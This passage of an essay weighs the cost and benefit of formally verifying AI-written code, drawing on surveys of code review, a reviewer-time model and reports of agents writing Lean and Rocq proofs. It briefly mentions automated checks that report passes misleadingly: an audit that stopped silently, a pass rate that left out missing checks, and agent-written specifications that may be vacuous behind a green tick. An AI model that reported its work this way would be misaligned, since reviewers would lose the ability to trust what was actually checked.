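The contest has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) takes this as evidence of the effectiveness of the library's existing tests and of Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour while a program runs. Miri has found dozens of bugs in the library, so this explanation has some merit.

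It is probably not the whole explanation, though. Cook and colleagues count more than 74 soundness bugs, faults that break Rust's safety guarantees, reported in the library over the previous three years. Le Blanc and Lam suggest that people who set out to prove code correct may be less likely to notice that it isn't. The easiest functions also came first. Le Blanc and Lam judged that, in the challenge they worked on, 67% of the functions that directly used a particular unsafe operation were trivially safe. Nobody had solved either of the challenges on code that runs several tasks at once, and other important parts of the library, including text strings and vectors, were covered only partly or not at all.

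The contest did turn up other problems, which the library's maintainers have fixed: missing safety labels, incorrect comments about safety, an error in the documentation, and wrong results from some low-level instructions that shift several numbers at once. The wrong results were found in a challenge that entrants solved by random testing, without a formal proof.

This affects the benefit side of the weekly sum. In C Common, the specialists found almost one issue for every two entry points. In the Rust library, thousands of proofs found no new vulnerability. The targets differ in many ways, but the Rust code had a stricter compiler and had been checked with Miri, which left less for a verifier to find. Dodds described the same problem with clients who could still benefit from cheaper methods. Proofs find fewer bugs when a team's other checks are better, so for proofs to be worthwhile, the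 team has to place more value on the guarantee itself.

A guarantee can help a developer notice when a later change breaks something, and it can reassure the millions of people who use the software. But most of those people don't write the proof, and a developer may not notice a benefit for months. Verifying well-tested code will usually look like a waste of time if it is judged only by the bugs it finds in a given week.

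Unlike the C Common proofs, the contest proofs were also kept in a separate copy of the code, which the organisers periodically updated to match the official Rust library. A developer who changed the official library therefore did not automatically see which proofs the change would break. Cook and colleagues want to move the contracts and proofs into the official version, so that maintaining them becomes part of normal development. They have made a start, since the Rust language team has accepted contracts as an experimental feature.

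### What experienced users say

The two interview studies from 2025 cover people who had already got past the first obstacles. Brugger and colleagues drew four success factors from their 29 interviews: verifying the most critical parts of a system, starting early, using mature tools, and choosing tools that fit the way the team already works. Besides the problems of cost, specifications, expertise and upkeep, they list automation that is hard to control as a barrier.

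The finding on workflow matches Amazon's experience. One interviewee said that you can't ask engineers to completely change the way they work. Another said that engineering teams rejected automatically generated code because it looked horrible and no human would have written it. Eleven people had used CI in their verification projects and found it very useful. Sixteen raised concerns about performance, and they wanted results sooner than a CI system needs to deliver them. One was annoyed by any proof that took more than ten seconds, and another called it unbearable to wait over 30 seconds for meaningful feedback. Amazon's 88-second median would be too slow for either of them while writing code, but it is fast enough for checking a finished change.

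Fifteen of the 29 also found it hard to communicate with people who were not verification experts. One said they could either ask for trust or lay out all the issues. Help from experts can hide this difficulty. *Usability Lessons Towards Adopting Deductive Verification in Mainstream Rust Development* describes a Rust programmer with no background in verification who verified a practical data structure with two tools. But the developers of both tools were available throughout to explain them and fix their bugs. Most programmers would not have that support, and a success story can easily leave it out too.

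Mugnier and colleagues asked their 14 Dafny users how verification had changed the rest of their work. It had not replaced testing. One participant's team tested its verified code extensively on generated inputs, then ran it alongside the existing system for months and still found seven or eight differences. Another participant had a correct proof for a small routine, but the routine failed its tests because the translator from Dafny to another language, which was part of the trusted base, had a bug.

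Code review changed more. Participants generally concentrated on the specifications and did not read the proofs, since the verifier had already checked them. Three participants still described the reviews as quite large, because one change could affect the specification and the translated version as well as the code with its proof.

The two studies seem to disagree about what happens when the code changes. Most of what Brugger and colleagues heard about upkeep was negative, which is the reason for the advice to verify code that has stopped changing. But several of the Dafny users said proofs made change easier. If a developer rewrote a function to make it faster and the old specification still held, the verifier could confirm that nothing had broken. That let them try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. When a specification failed, the failure showed them which behaviour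 the change had affected.

Both accounts can be right, because they describe different kinds of change. A proof helps most when the code changes but its purpose stays the same. If the purpose changes, someone has to rewrite the specification and often the proof too. Unstable proofs add to the work, and one of the 14 Dafny users spent a month on a major reorganisation to deal with them. Three had never had the problem, probably because their proofs were simple. Others avoided it by breaking proofs into small steps and relying less on automation, which meant writing more by hand.

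Brugger and colleagues recommend starting verification early, when it can still influence the design, but early code also changes the most. They advise balancing early verification against the stability of the design, which is sensible but hard to do in a product that changes every week. At Amazon, specialists were available to help when a change broke a proof. Chong and colleagues did not know what would happen once those specialists moved to other projects, or how to get future developers to repair a broken proof as readily as they would a unit test.

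## How does the cost-benefit sum change when agents write the code?

Under the weekly rule that Reid and colleagues proposed, the developer who writes the code also spends hours on its proof and hopes to save at least that much time in return. When a coding agent writes the code, the company pays for computation instead, and most of the human time goes to a reviewer deciding whether to accept the result.

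*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) gives an example of what agent-written code costs. Abenhaïm is the only developer of a programming tool with about 718,000 lines of code, and wanted its sessions to keep running after a user closes their window. An agent made the change across 189 files in three days, for $2,430. Together with an earlier preparatory change, it added nearly 35,000 lines. Abenhaïm skimmed the specification and read none of the code. Reading the added lines would take a reviewer about 87 hours at 400 lines an hour, which is an assumed but generous speed.

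Few teams go that far, so the time that agents save on writing code often goes into auditing and verifying it. Baolin and Harvey report this in *Balancing AI tensions*, based on a qualitative analysis of software engineers at large companies.

### How heavy is the review load?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Fifty-nine percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and about half had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

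However, 83% also said that agents had reduced their workload. Review may limit how much these developers can get done even if it takes no more time than writing the code used to.

The survey has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a site that pays study participants, without aiming for a representative sample. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. The 69% is also based on respondents' opinions, and nobody measured how long the reviews took.

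In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) report on interviews with five practitioners. One was Strässle, who became an author only after Stolze had settled the themes. Another described "the bottleneck clearly moving to review", and a third estimated that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. That ratio would rise if agents generated code faster, even if reviewers worked at the same speed, so it doesn't show that reviews have become slower.

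*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, with 2,590 responses from developers at a large software company, about 9% of those emailed. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15 to 25% of a 40-hour week. Developers blamed AI for larger and more numerous pull requests, and for authors who took too little care over what they submitted. Those who used AI to help with reviewing reported no less difficulty keeping up. AI reviewers may still help, since the people with the longest queues may be the keenest to try them.

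### Where the 91% comes from

Many sources repeat the claim that AI has increased review times by 91%. Abenhaïm, citing a systematic review, gives the figure as "up to 91%". *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, describes it as a rise in the time spent reviewing each pull request.

A 2025 report by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that review time was 91% higher in the quarters when developers used AI most than in those when they used it least. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company analysed records from 1,255 teams with more than 10,000 developers, comparing each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The 91% is the overall result, so it is wrong to describe the increase as "up to 91%".

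Faros doesn't define review time there, so it could mean minutes of reading or the days a pull request stays open. It probably doesn't mean reading time, because developers also merged 98% more pull requests. If each one had taken 91% longer to read, total reading time would have risen to about 3.8 times its old level (1.98 × 1.91). Someone who used to review for 5 hours a week would now need about 19, far above the 6 to 10 hours that Newman and colleagues found at their company.

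Anything else that changed between the two periods could also have contributed to the increase. Most of the developers used AI only to complete lines as they typed, so the figure is weak evidence about agents.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and reports even larger increases, of 199.6% in the average time in review and 441.5% in the median. These figures clearly come from task-tracking systems, which record how long a task stays at each stage, including the hours when nobody is reading. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. Faros warns that the two reports cover different samples, so the rise from 91% to 199.6% is not a trend.

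The longer waits are consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up, and Faros also found 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review. But neither report shows how much reading time a proof could save reviewers.

Data from public repositories is more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, perhaps because many are small and well defined. Pull requests from four of the five agents also attracted more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through only 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code.

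A pull request may merge quickly because it was easy to review or because nobody reviewed it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human work. They caution that such results can reverse under different reasonable choices of method, such as whether to count the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer.

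### A model of the reviewer's time

Suppose that reading all the code in a change takes R minutes. A proof makes a share k of that reading unnecessary, because the reviewer no longer has to check what the verifier has established. In return, the reviewer spends S minutes on the specification and A minutes on the verification report, to see what the tool checked and what it assumed. The proof saves attention only if

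S + A < kR.

With invented values of R = 60, S = 15 and A = 5 minutes, a proof that replaces half of the reading (k = 0.5) saves 30 minutes of reading but takes 20, a net gain of 10. If it replaces a fifth (k = 0.2), it saves 12 minutes and still takes 20, a net loss of 8. The break-even point is k = 1/3.

The value of k depends mostly on how much the specification covers. Amazon's harness for looking up an item in a list proved that the lookup was safe, but not that it returned the right item, so a reviewer would still have to check the code for that. k also depends on the reviewer's habits, and is zero for someone who reads every line anyway, however good the proof is.

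Whether a proof saves time also depends on the size of the change. A proof that needs 20 minutes of attention can't save time on a change that takes 15 minutes to read, even at k = 1. If the change takes 300 minutes to read and the specification is no longer than before, a k of 7% is enough. Proofs therefore save the most attention where a short specification covers a lot of code. For example, "the output is in order and contains the same items" can describe either a ten-line sorting routine or a thousand-line one.

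There are good reasons not to treat S and A as negligible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that when AI writes both the code and its tests, people also have to check that the tests capture what they wanted. They call this "a lateral shift, not reduction" in mental effort. People have to check a specification that an agent wrote in the same way.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering and relied on agents and automatic checks. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report left missing checks out of its pass rate, counting only those that had returned a result. A reviewer who only glances at whether a proof passed can likewise miss what was never checked.

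Failed proofs add a further cost. If the agent simply tries again, the company pays for more computation and the reviewer loses nothing. But sometimes the agent gives up, and the reviewer spends F minutes working out why and then has to read all the code after all. If this happens with probability p, the average saving per change is

(1 − p)kR − S − A − pF.

With F = 20 and k = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% cuts the saving from 10 minutes to 5, and a rate of 20% removes it. This slightly understates the benefit of verification, since some failures reveal a real bug. The saving also has to cover the cost of computation. If a reviewer's time costs $120 an hour, saving 10 minutes justifies spending at most $20 on the proof.

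Another assumption in the model is that the reviewer would otherwise have read all the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Someone who would have skimmed the change for 10 minutes needs twice as long just to read the specification and report. The proof then requires extra attention, and the team has to justify it by the errors that skimming would have missed.

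### Why count by the change?

Reid and colleagues chose a week because developers give up on a tool that takes too long to help them. Nobody has to keep an agent motivated through ten weeks of proof work. The reviewer handles one change at a time, and the effort spent reading the specification and the effort saved on the code both fall within the same review.

A team can also save time over the week and still waste some of it on proofs. Suppose it reviews 20 changes a week with the values above. Proofs save 10 minutes on each of 12 changes and lose 8 minutes on each of the other 8. The team is 56 minutes ahead, so verification passes the weekly test. But if the team had asked for proofs only on the 12 changes where they save time, it would have saved 120 minutes. It can decide separately for each change, provided it can tell roughly in advance where a proof will save time.

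Some of the work is shared across several changes. Once a reviewer has accepted a specification, a later change that leaves it untouched needs almost no time for S. The saving at k = 0.5 then rises from 10 minutes to 25, and the loss at k = 0.2 becomes a gain of 7 minutes. A proof that loses time on its first change can therefore be worthwhile if more changes to the same code will follow. Setting up the verifier is also shared work. If that takes someone 40 hours, a team that saves 10 minutes per change needs 240 changes to recover the time.

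The person who started the agent can also do some of the reviewer's work. They know what they asked for, so they can probably check a specification faster than a colleague who sees it for the first time. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends refusing to review a change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose, the test output and evidence that someone ran it.

### Should people still read the code?

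Organisations have already adopted opposite rules on human code review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a version of Linux, that require human review of every pull request.

Kleppmann would prefer a proof to a human review. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI produces nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Eventually people could ignore the code agents write, just as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. In the model, this means k is close to 1. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls formal specifications the only scalable way to check AI-written code against what the user wanted, but it counts ordinary tests as partial specifications, which weakens the claim.

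The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing. A compiler follows the definition of a programming language, which is the same for every program, and any of those programs can expose a mistake in the compiler. An agent starts from a request that leaves a lot unspecified, and each new feature needs its own specification. Ferris and Bonilla make a similar objection, and add that when people could no longer check a compiler's output by hand, they turned to other kinds of assurance, including standard test suites, random testing and eventually compilers with proofs of correctness.

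Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, and that reading a specification still takes expertise. His argument works only for the properties that someone has specified, so it doesn't cover a slow response, a confusing design or a leak of private data if nobody thought to rule it out. A reviewer can skip all the code only if the specification includes everything they would have looked for.

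In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers without a proof that the code is correct, because they can find defects, enforce conventions and explain changes to the team at lower cost. He considers compulsory human review of agents' code a dead end because people will approve whatever looks right and the queue will grow as the agents get faster. He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

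Monperrus is right that human review is an imperfect safeguard. He cites research at Microsoft which found that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. But the same research found that reviews are mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable, so an agent would have to replace those benefits. Monperrus suggests that agents can write explanations on demand. He presents no evidence that people learn as much from these as from reviews, and he admits that teams may lose informal conversations that matter.

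Agents can also share blind spots, especially when the same model writes and reviews the code. Monperrus proposes using several models. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests and found that 93.4% of the 617 suspicious places were each flagged by only one tool. Osmani sees this as a reason to combine tools. The low overlap also means each tool missed most of what the others flagged, unless many of the flags were false alarms. In either case, approval from a single tool is weak evidence that the code is correct.

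Abenhaïm's project gives Monperrus some support. The agent audited its specification and code 31 times and made about 201 corrections before anyone ran the program, and no bug appeared in about thirty sessions of use by the tool's own developer. The audits stopped after two in a row found nothing, but the one just before them had found ten defects. The code may have been correct by then, or the model may have been unable to recognise the errors that remained, and the developer's sessions aren't enough evidence to tell which.

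Ferris and Bonilla saw more trouble. Reviewing agents were useful on the healthcare platform, but the operator had to judge what each one had examined. One automatic monitor mistook a long-running task for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the service. A proof checker is more dependable than a reviewing agent because it applies fixed rules. But an agent can notice problems that no specification covers, so a team has reason to use both.

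Another reason to read code is to understand it. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, using language models for much of the sorting, and proposed a theory of how agents affect review. According to the theory, careful review helps a team feel responsible for a change and teaches less experienced developers, while shallow review leads to "comprehension debt", where the team owns code that nobody understands. The evidence for the theory is what practitioners say.

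Some other evidence supports it. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent. A practitioner in Stolze and Strässle's study recalled a project where AI-written changes had piled up for months, and the team had to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 50% of respondents said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed.

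A proof can save less time if the reviewer also needs to understand the code. Suppose a team wants its reviewer to spend 35 of the 60 minutes learning how the code works. Then k can't exceed 25/60, or about 0.42, and a proof can save at most 5 minutes. Reading the specification doesn't fully replace those 35 minutes, because an engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how the code works as well as what it should do.

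How much this matters depends on the software. Osmani points out that someone working alone on a prototype has no team to inform, while a company with an old system and many users has a lot to lose. Developers can also come to understand the code without reviewing it, by studying it after it has been merged or working through the design together beforehand. If agents do most of the later maintenance, fewer people may need to know the details.

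Responsibility is a weaker reason to read every line. Osmani wants a person to answer for each important change, since "you cannot page a model at 3am", but thinks line-by-line reading has already ended because there is too much code. Managers routinely answer for work they haven't inspected in full. They need evidence good enough to base a decision on, and a proof can be part of that evidence.

Kleppmann, Monperrus and Osmani still expect people to decide what the software should do. The case for not reading the code is therefore strongest where people have already made that decision. If an agent rewrites a function to run faster and its accepted specification stays the same, the reviewer has little to learn about its purpose, and a proof can settle most of the remaining questions. The case is much weaker for a new feature in a system that people will maintain for years, even if the proof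 succeeds on the first attempt.

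## How much of the proof work can AI agents do?

A proof can save a reviewer time only if the agent manages to produce one. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4 took 20 person-years. At that rate, the nearly 35,000 lines that Abenhaïm's agent added in three days would take about 80 person-years to verify.

### One expert and one agent in 2025

In September 2025, Dodds, the Galois scientist who had found formal methods hard to sell, tried having an AI agent do the expert's job. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the proof assistant Lean. He tried it on a paper he had co-written in 2009 about programs that run several tasks at once. The paper assigns each task permissions, which control what the task may do, and presents a logic for proving that tasks keep to them.

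Dodds had already tried AI models designed to prove single theorems. They hadn't helped, because proving theorems was only a small part of his work in Lean. He also had to choose concepts, express them in Lean, break big theorems into small ones and work out why Lean had rejected something. A poor definition could force him to rewrite everything that depended on it.

Claude Code could attempt all of these jobs. Dodds asked it for a plan and then directed it through the stages one at a time. The agent would write a proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again. People find Lean's strictness exhausting, but it gave the agent detailed feedback.

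The agent got through about half of the plan and produced 2,535 lines of Lean. Dodds wrote almost none of them, but he thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Each request took 5 to 10 minutes, during which he couldn't do much else. The agent often got stuck on an error and kept trying the same thing.

The most serious mistakes were rare. The agent would get a concept wrong, write the error into its comments and later rely on them. Lean reported no error, and Dodds noticed that something was wrong only because of his experience. He trusted the theorems, since Lean had checked them, but was less sure of the definitions, which he would have had to audit by hand.

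### Larger proofs in 2026

Microsoft researchers had a false start too. They wanted to verify the algorithms in a standard computer science textbook, so they trained models on more than a million lines of code and proofs in F\*, a language for verified programs. The training helped, but the models still weren't good enough, and the team set the work aside. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes how the team returned to the idea with coding agents. The team verified about 50 of the textbook's algorithms and data structures in a matter of weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

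The best comparison with human work comes from CertiRocq, a compiler that researchers are verifying in Rocq. Each of its steps rewrites the program and needs a proof that the rewriting preserves the program's meaning. Experts took several months to write a 4,200-line proof for one step. Paraskevopoulou had Claude Code prove a closely related step, guiding the agent but writing none of the proof code. That proof took 94.5 hours and was about 6,000 lines long. However, the experts had the harder task, because the agent could use their proof as a template.

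Few people have estimated how much human time proofs would still take if agents did most of the work. Category Labs, which works on blockchain software, spent four person-weeks proving by hand that an account can always pay its transaction fees. It now thinks agents could do more than 95% of that proof, which would cut the time to less than one person-week. This is a guess about a proof that already exists, and it presumably includes time for supervising the agents, since the other 5% would take a person only about a day.

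The largest proof is in mathematics. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so an agent could see what to prove next. One researcher gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

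These are success stories, and people are more likely to publish a proof that worked. Benchmarks are less selective. Claude Code had high success rates on CLEVER, a set of verification tasks in Lean, according to ScienceToStartup's summary of *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026). The tasks include writing specifications and verifying whole programs.

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Ten months later, Anthropic published a study of ordinary software that went much further than any of the program proofs above.

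### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes joint work with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on widely used software. Dino Distefano, who also led the paper on Infer at Facebook, is a co-author.

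A fuzz test is a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library. If the library reads XML files, the bytes are used as the contents of a file. A fuzzer runs this program on millions of strings and checks for crashes. The test doesn't list right answers, and it already works on any string, so nobody has to generalise it before using it in a proof.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the team converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically. In words, each theorem has this form:

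for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally when it runs on x.

In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "normally" means without crashes, memory-safety errors or failed assertions. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable share of them. The proofs cover all of these inputs for 239 entry points across the 123 libraries.

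Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and they are very long for what they establish. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 developers needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C, which usually compiles to several instructions, and they proved a much stronger property. The length matters less than it would for a person's proof, because Rocq checks every line and nobody has to read the proofs.

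*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both put the total at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion. The lower figure is more plausible, because the total would be about 143 million if each of the 239 entry points needed 600,000 lines.

### Why verify machine code?

CBMC and Kani, the verifiers that Amazon used, start from source code or something close to it. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs are about the compiled program, a sequence of RISC-V processor instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues for working at this level. A compiler bug can't undermine the proof, because the proof is about what the compiler produced. The same method works for any programming language, and even for handwritten machine code. Machine instructions also have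 simpler rules than a language like C, so people have a smaller model to check. However, each proof is longer, which used to rule the method out for most software but is much less of a problem when an agent writes the proof.

RISC-V keeps the model small because its instructions are simple. Leip compares two versions of the standard function that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The RISC-V version, from a compact C library called musl, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version that Leip's team had to deal with comes from glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use, and is written for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. It has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

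Claude verified the RISC-V versions of these libraries, which few people use. The Anthropic study acknowledges, in a passage Leip quotes, that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", with glibc. A memory error in the source code will usually affect every version, so a proof for RISC-V is good evidence about the others, but it doesn't prove anything about them. A different compiler can introduce its own bugs, and the proof doesn't cover the code in a different C library.

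Leip's team at two security companies, Zellic and V12, is trying to close this gap. The team started in mid-September 2026, using AI models guided by experts, and by the end of October it had published a proof about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc built in. The theorem assumes one particular processor model, a single thread and no outside interference. It does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins. Six weeks is very fast for a result of this kind, but the team has not yet shown that it can verify hundreds of x86 libraries.

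### No new specification for each library

Better provers are only part of the reason Anthropic and Theorem reached 123 libraries. They also avoided writing specifications, which had delayed some of the projects in Brugger and colleagues' interviews more than the proofs had. "The program exits normally" means the same thing for an XML reader and an image decoder, so the team needed to define it only once, along with the model of the processor and operating system. The fuzz tests supplied the rest, since they already contained the choice of which functions to call and the code to prepare the data.

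In 2020, Reid and colleagues at Google recommended reusing tests for proofs, and Amazon did so with the fuzz tests for its QUIC code. With agents, the same idea has worked on a far larger scale than either team reached. This suggests that the Google team was right about where to find specifications but lacked a strong enough prover.

Amazon's Autoharness also relied on a fixed property, but it had to invent the inputs, so a failure could mean either a bug or an unrealistic input. The fuzz tests were less ambiguous because someone who knew the library wrote each one to supply sensible inputs, and because a library that reads files from untrusted sources should handle any string of bytes.

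In the Anthropic study, the libraries' maintainers didn't have to learn Rocq, install anything or spend ten weeks on a proof that might fail. The weekly rule is easy to satisfy when developers have to do almost no work.

A proof that code never crashes replaces only a small part of a reviewer's reading, but a reviewer who has seen the same specification many times needs almost no time to check it. In the earlier example, reading the code took 60 minutes and checking the verification report took 5. With a familiar specification, the proof saves the reviewer time if it replaces more than about 8% of the reading, compared with a third for a new specification.

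However, most of the code in the study was not new. OSS-Fuzz libraries come with fuzz tests that people have used and corrected for years, but a feature that an agent has just written has none. The agent can write fuzz tests too, but then it also chooses which functions the proof will cover. A reviewer has to check that choice, which reduces the work saved.

Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* describes another way to get specifications without writing them, using a tool for translating Rocq code into Lean. From any piece of Rocq source, the tool generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, and the AI model has to produce both a translation and a proof that it satisfies the theorem. Theorem argues that this could extend to a lot of ordinary development, since many new features mostly transform existing ones without changing what they mean. That may be true of most lines in a change,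 but the old code can't specify the part that is new, and it passes on any mistakes it contains, as the wrong test in Hifitime would have done.

Some properties need their own specification because no fuzz test can express them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind verified parts of the software behind the Signal messaging app, also as machine code. They wanted to prove, for example, that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages. A person worked with one agent to write the specifications, and a team of other agents then looked for proofs without human help. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

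The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. The agents therefore did nearly all of the writing, with about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. But at 400 lines an hour, the generous speed assumed earlier for ordinary code, a person would need about 65 hours to read the trusted lines. Other projects could reuse the processor rules, so some of that reading would serve more than one project.

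Public standards can also help. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic team used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Experts had written and debated that standard long before the proof. Few companies have specifications as precise for their own products.

### Finding bugs along the way

To prove that a program never crashes, Claude has to show that every memory access uses a valid address. If some input makes an address invalid, Claude can't complete the proof for that access, but the conditions at that point in the proof help identify the input. Anyone can then run the fuzz test on that input to see whether the program fails.

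According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its memory. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. This is a much better yield than the Rust standard library contest had, though Rust's stricter compiler may explain much of the difference.

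The verification of Signal, like the Rust contest, found no new vulnerabilities. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the work took four weeks. The researchers also tested the system on older versions of Signal, and it correctly identified their known flaws, which makes the clean result on the current version more convincing.

A developer can get this benefit without finishing any proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 describe the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model wrote its descriptions in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling how systems behave. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two tasks runs first. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and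 Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real and call this method an excellent way to find them.

They also point out that the run didn't show the toolkit to be correct. Claude read the code and wrote its own description of it, and the proofs were about that description. This hardly matters for finding bugs. If a wrong description leads to a false bug report, the developer checks the real code and loses a few minutes. It is dangerous, though, if the proofs succeed and someone treats them as a guarantee that the code is correct.

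Cherny's experiment comes closer to the Google team's ideal than anything the team achieved itself, because the developer puts in very little effort and gets something to fix almost at once. Sixteen pull requests still take time to review, and Cherny, an expert on both Claude Code and the toolkit's purpose, is not a typical user. But even 16 hours of reviewing would be worthwhile for 16 real bugs, given that Amazon's C Common project took about 35 hours per issue.

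The AI models that write proofs can also be used to look for bugs directly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) looks at logic bugs, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect, so a program can be proved not to crash and still contain many of them. The study compared four ways of using language models, and the simplest worked best. A team that only wants to find bugs should therefore try asking a model to look for them before attempting a proof.

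### What is still expensive?

Proofs need a lot of computation. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that language models write), or roughly 460 per line. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that comes to $150,000. This is far less than years of mathematicians' salaries, but a company can't spend that much on an ordinary pull request. In the earlier example, a proof that saved the reviewer 10 minutes was worth at most $20.

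Failed attempts cost money as well. A post from the Fiducia project describes four days of trying to get Claude to finish a proof in Rocq, sometimes with several agents at once. Claude wrote about 1,000 lines of sensible groundwork and went through more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, but it kept producing proofs that only nearly worked. The attempt cost about $3,000, equal to 150 successful proofs at $20 a change, and left five intermediate statements unproved.

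The Fiducia author knew what was missing, but when an agent fails on new code, the reviewer may not know whether the code is wrong, the specification leaves out a necessary assumption, or the agent isn't good enough. CBMC settles the question when it finds a failing input, but a proof assistant shows only an unfinished proof. For a no-crash theorem, the agent can look for an input that crashes the program, but if it doesn't find one, the reviewer still doesn't know why the proof failed.

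Benchmarks tend to hide this problem. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, tested agents on 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus. Every task therefore has a solution, so any failure is the agent's. A reviewer with a new pull request doesn't know whether a proof exists. Even if a prover succeeded on 90% of provable tasks, the reviewer would still have to investigate one correct change in ten, which was enough to halve the time saved in the earlier model.

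Finished proofs can break when the code changes. According to Lean's slides on its own history (Lean, 2026), proofs for whole programs that depended on an automatic solver broke too easily after small edits to the code. Writing out the steps avoids some of this trouble, but proofs about machine code have an additional problem. A one-line edit or a new version of the compiler can change many instructions and move others to new addresses, and someone then has to run the agents again.

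An agent won't resent repairing the same proof every week, as the people in Brugger and colleagues' interviews did. If the specification stays the same, the reviewer may not even notice the repair. But the company still pays for it, and the price depends on how much of the old proof the agent can reuse. Suppose a proof costs $1,000 and the team merges 20 changes a week. Starting again each time would cost $20,000 a week, which is far too much for most software. Reusing 99% of the work would bring that down to $200 a week, or $10 a change, which is less than the $20 that 10 minutes of a reviewer's time is worth.

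## What does a passed verification check tell the reviewer?

Amazon showed proof results next to test results in CI, so developers could treat a proof as one more passing test. This was fairly safe because a specialist had usually written the proof and the library's developers had reviewed it. But a coding agent may write the code, the specification and the proof, and the reviewer sees the same green tick whether the specification is strict or vacuous.

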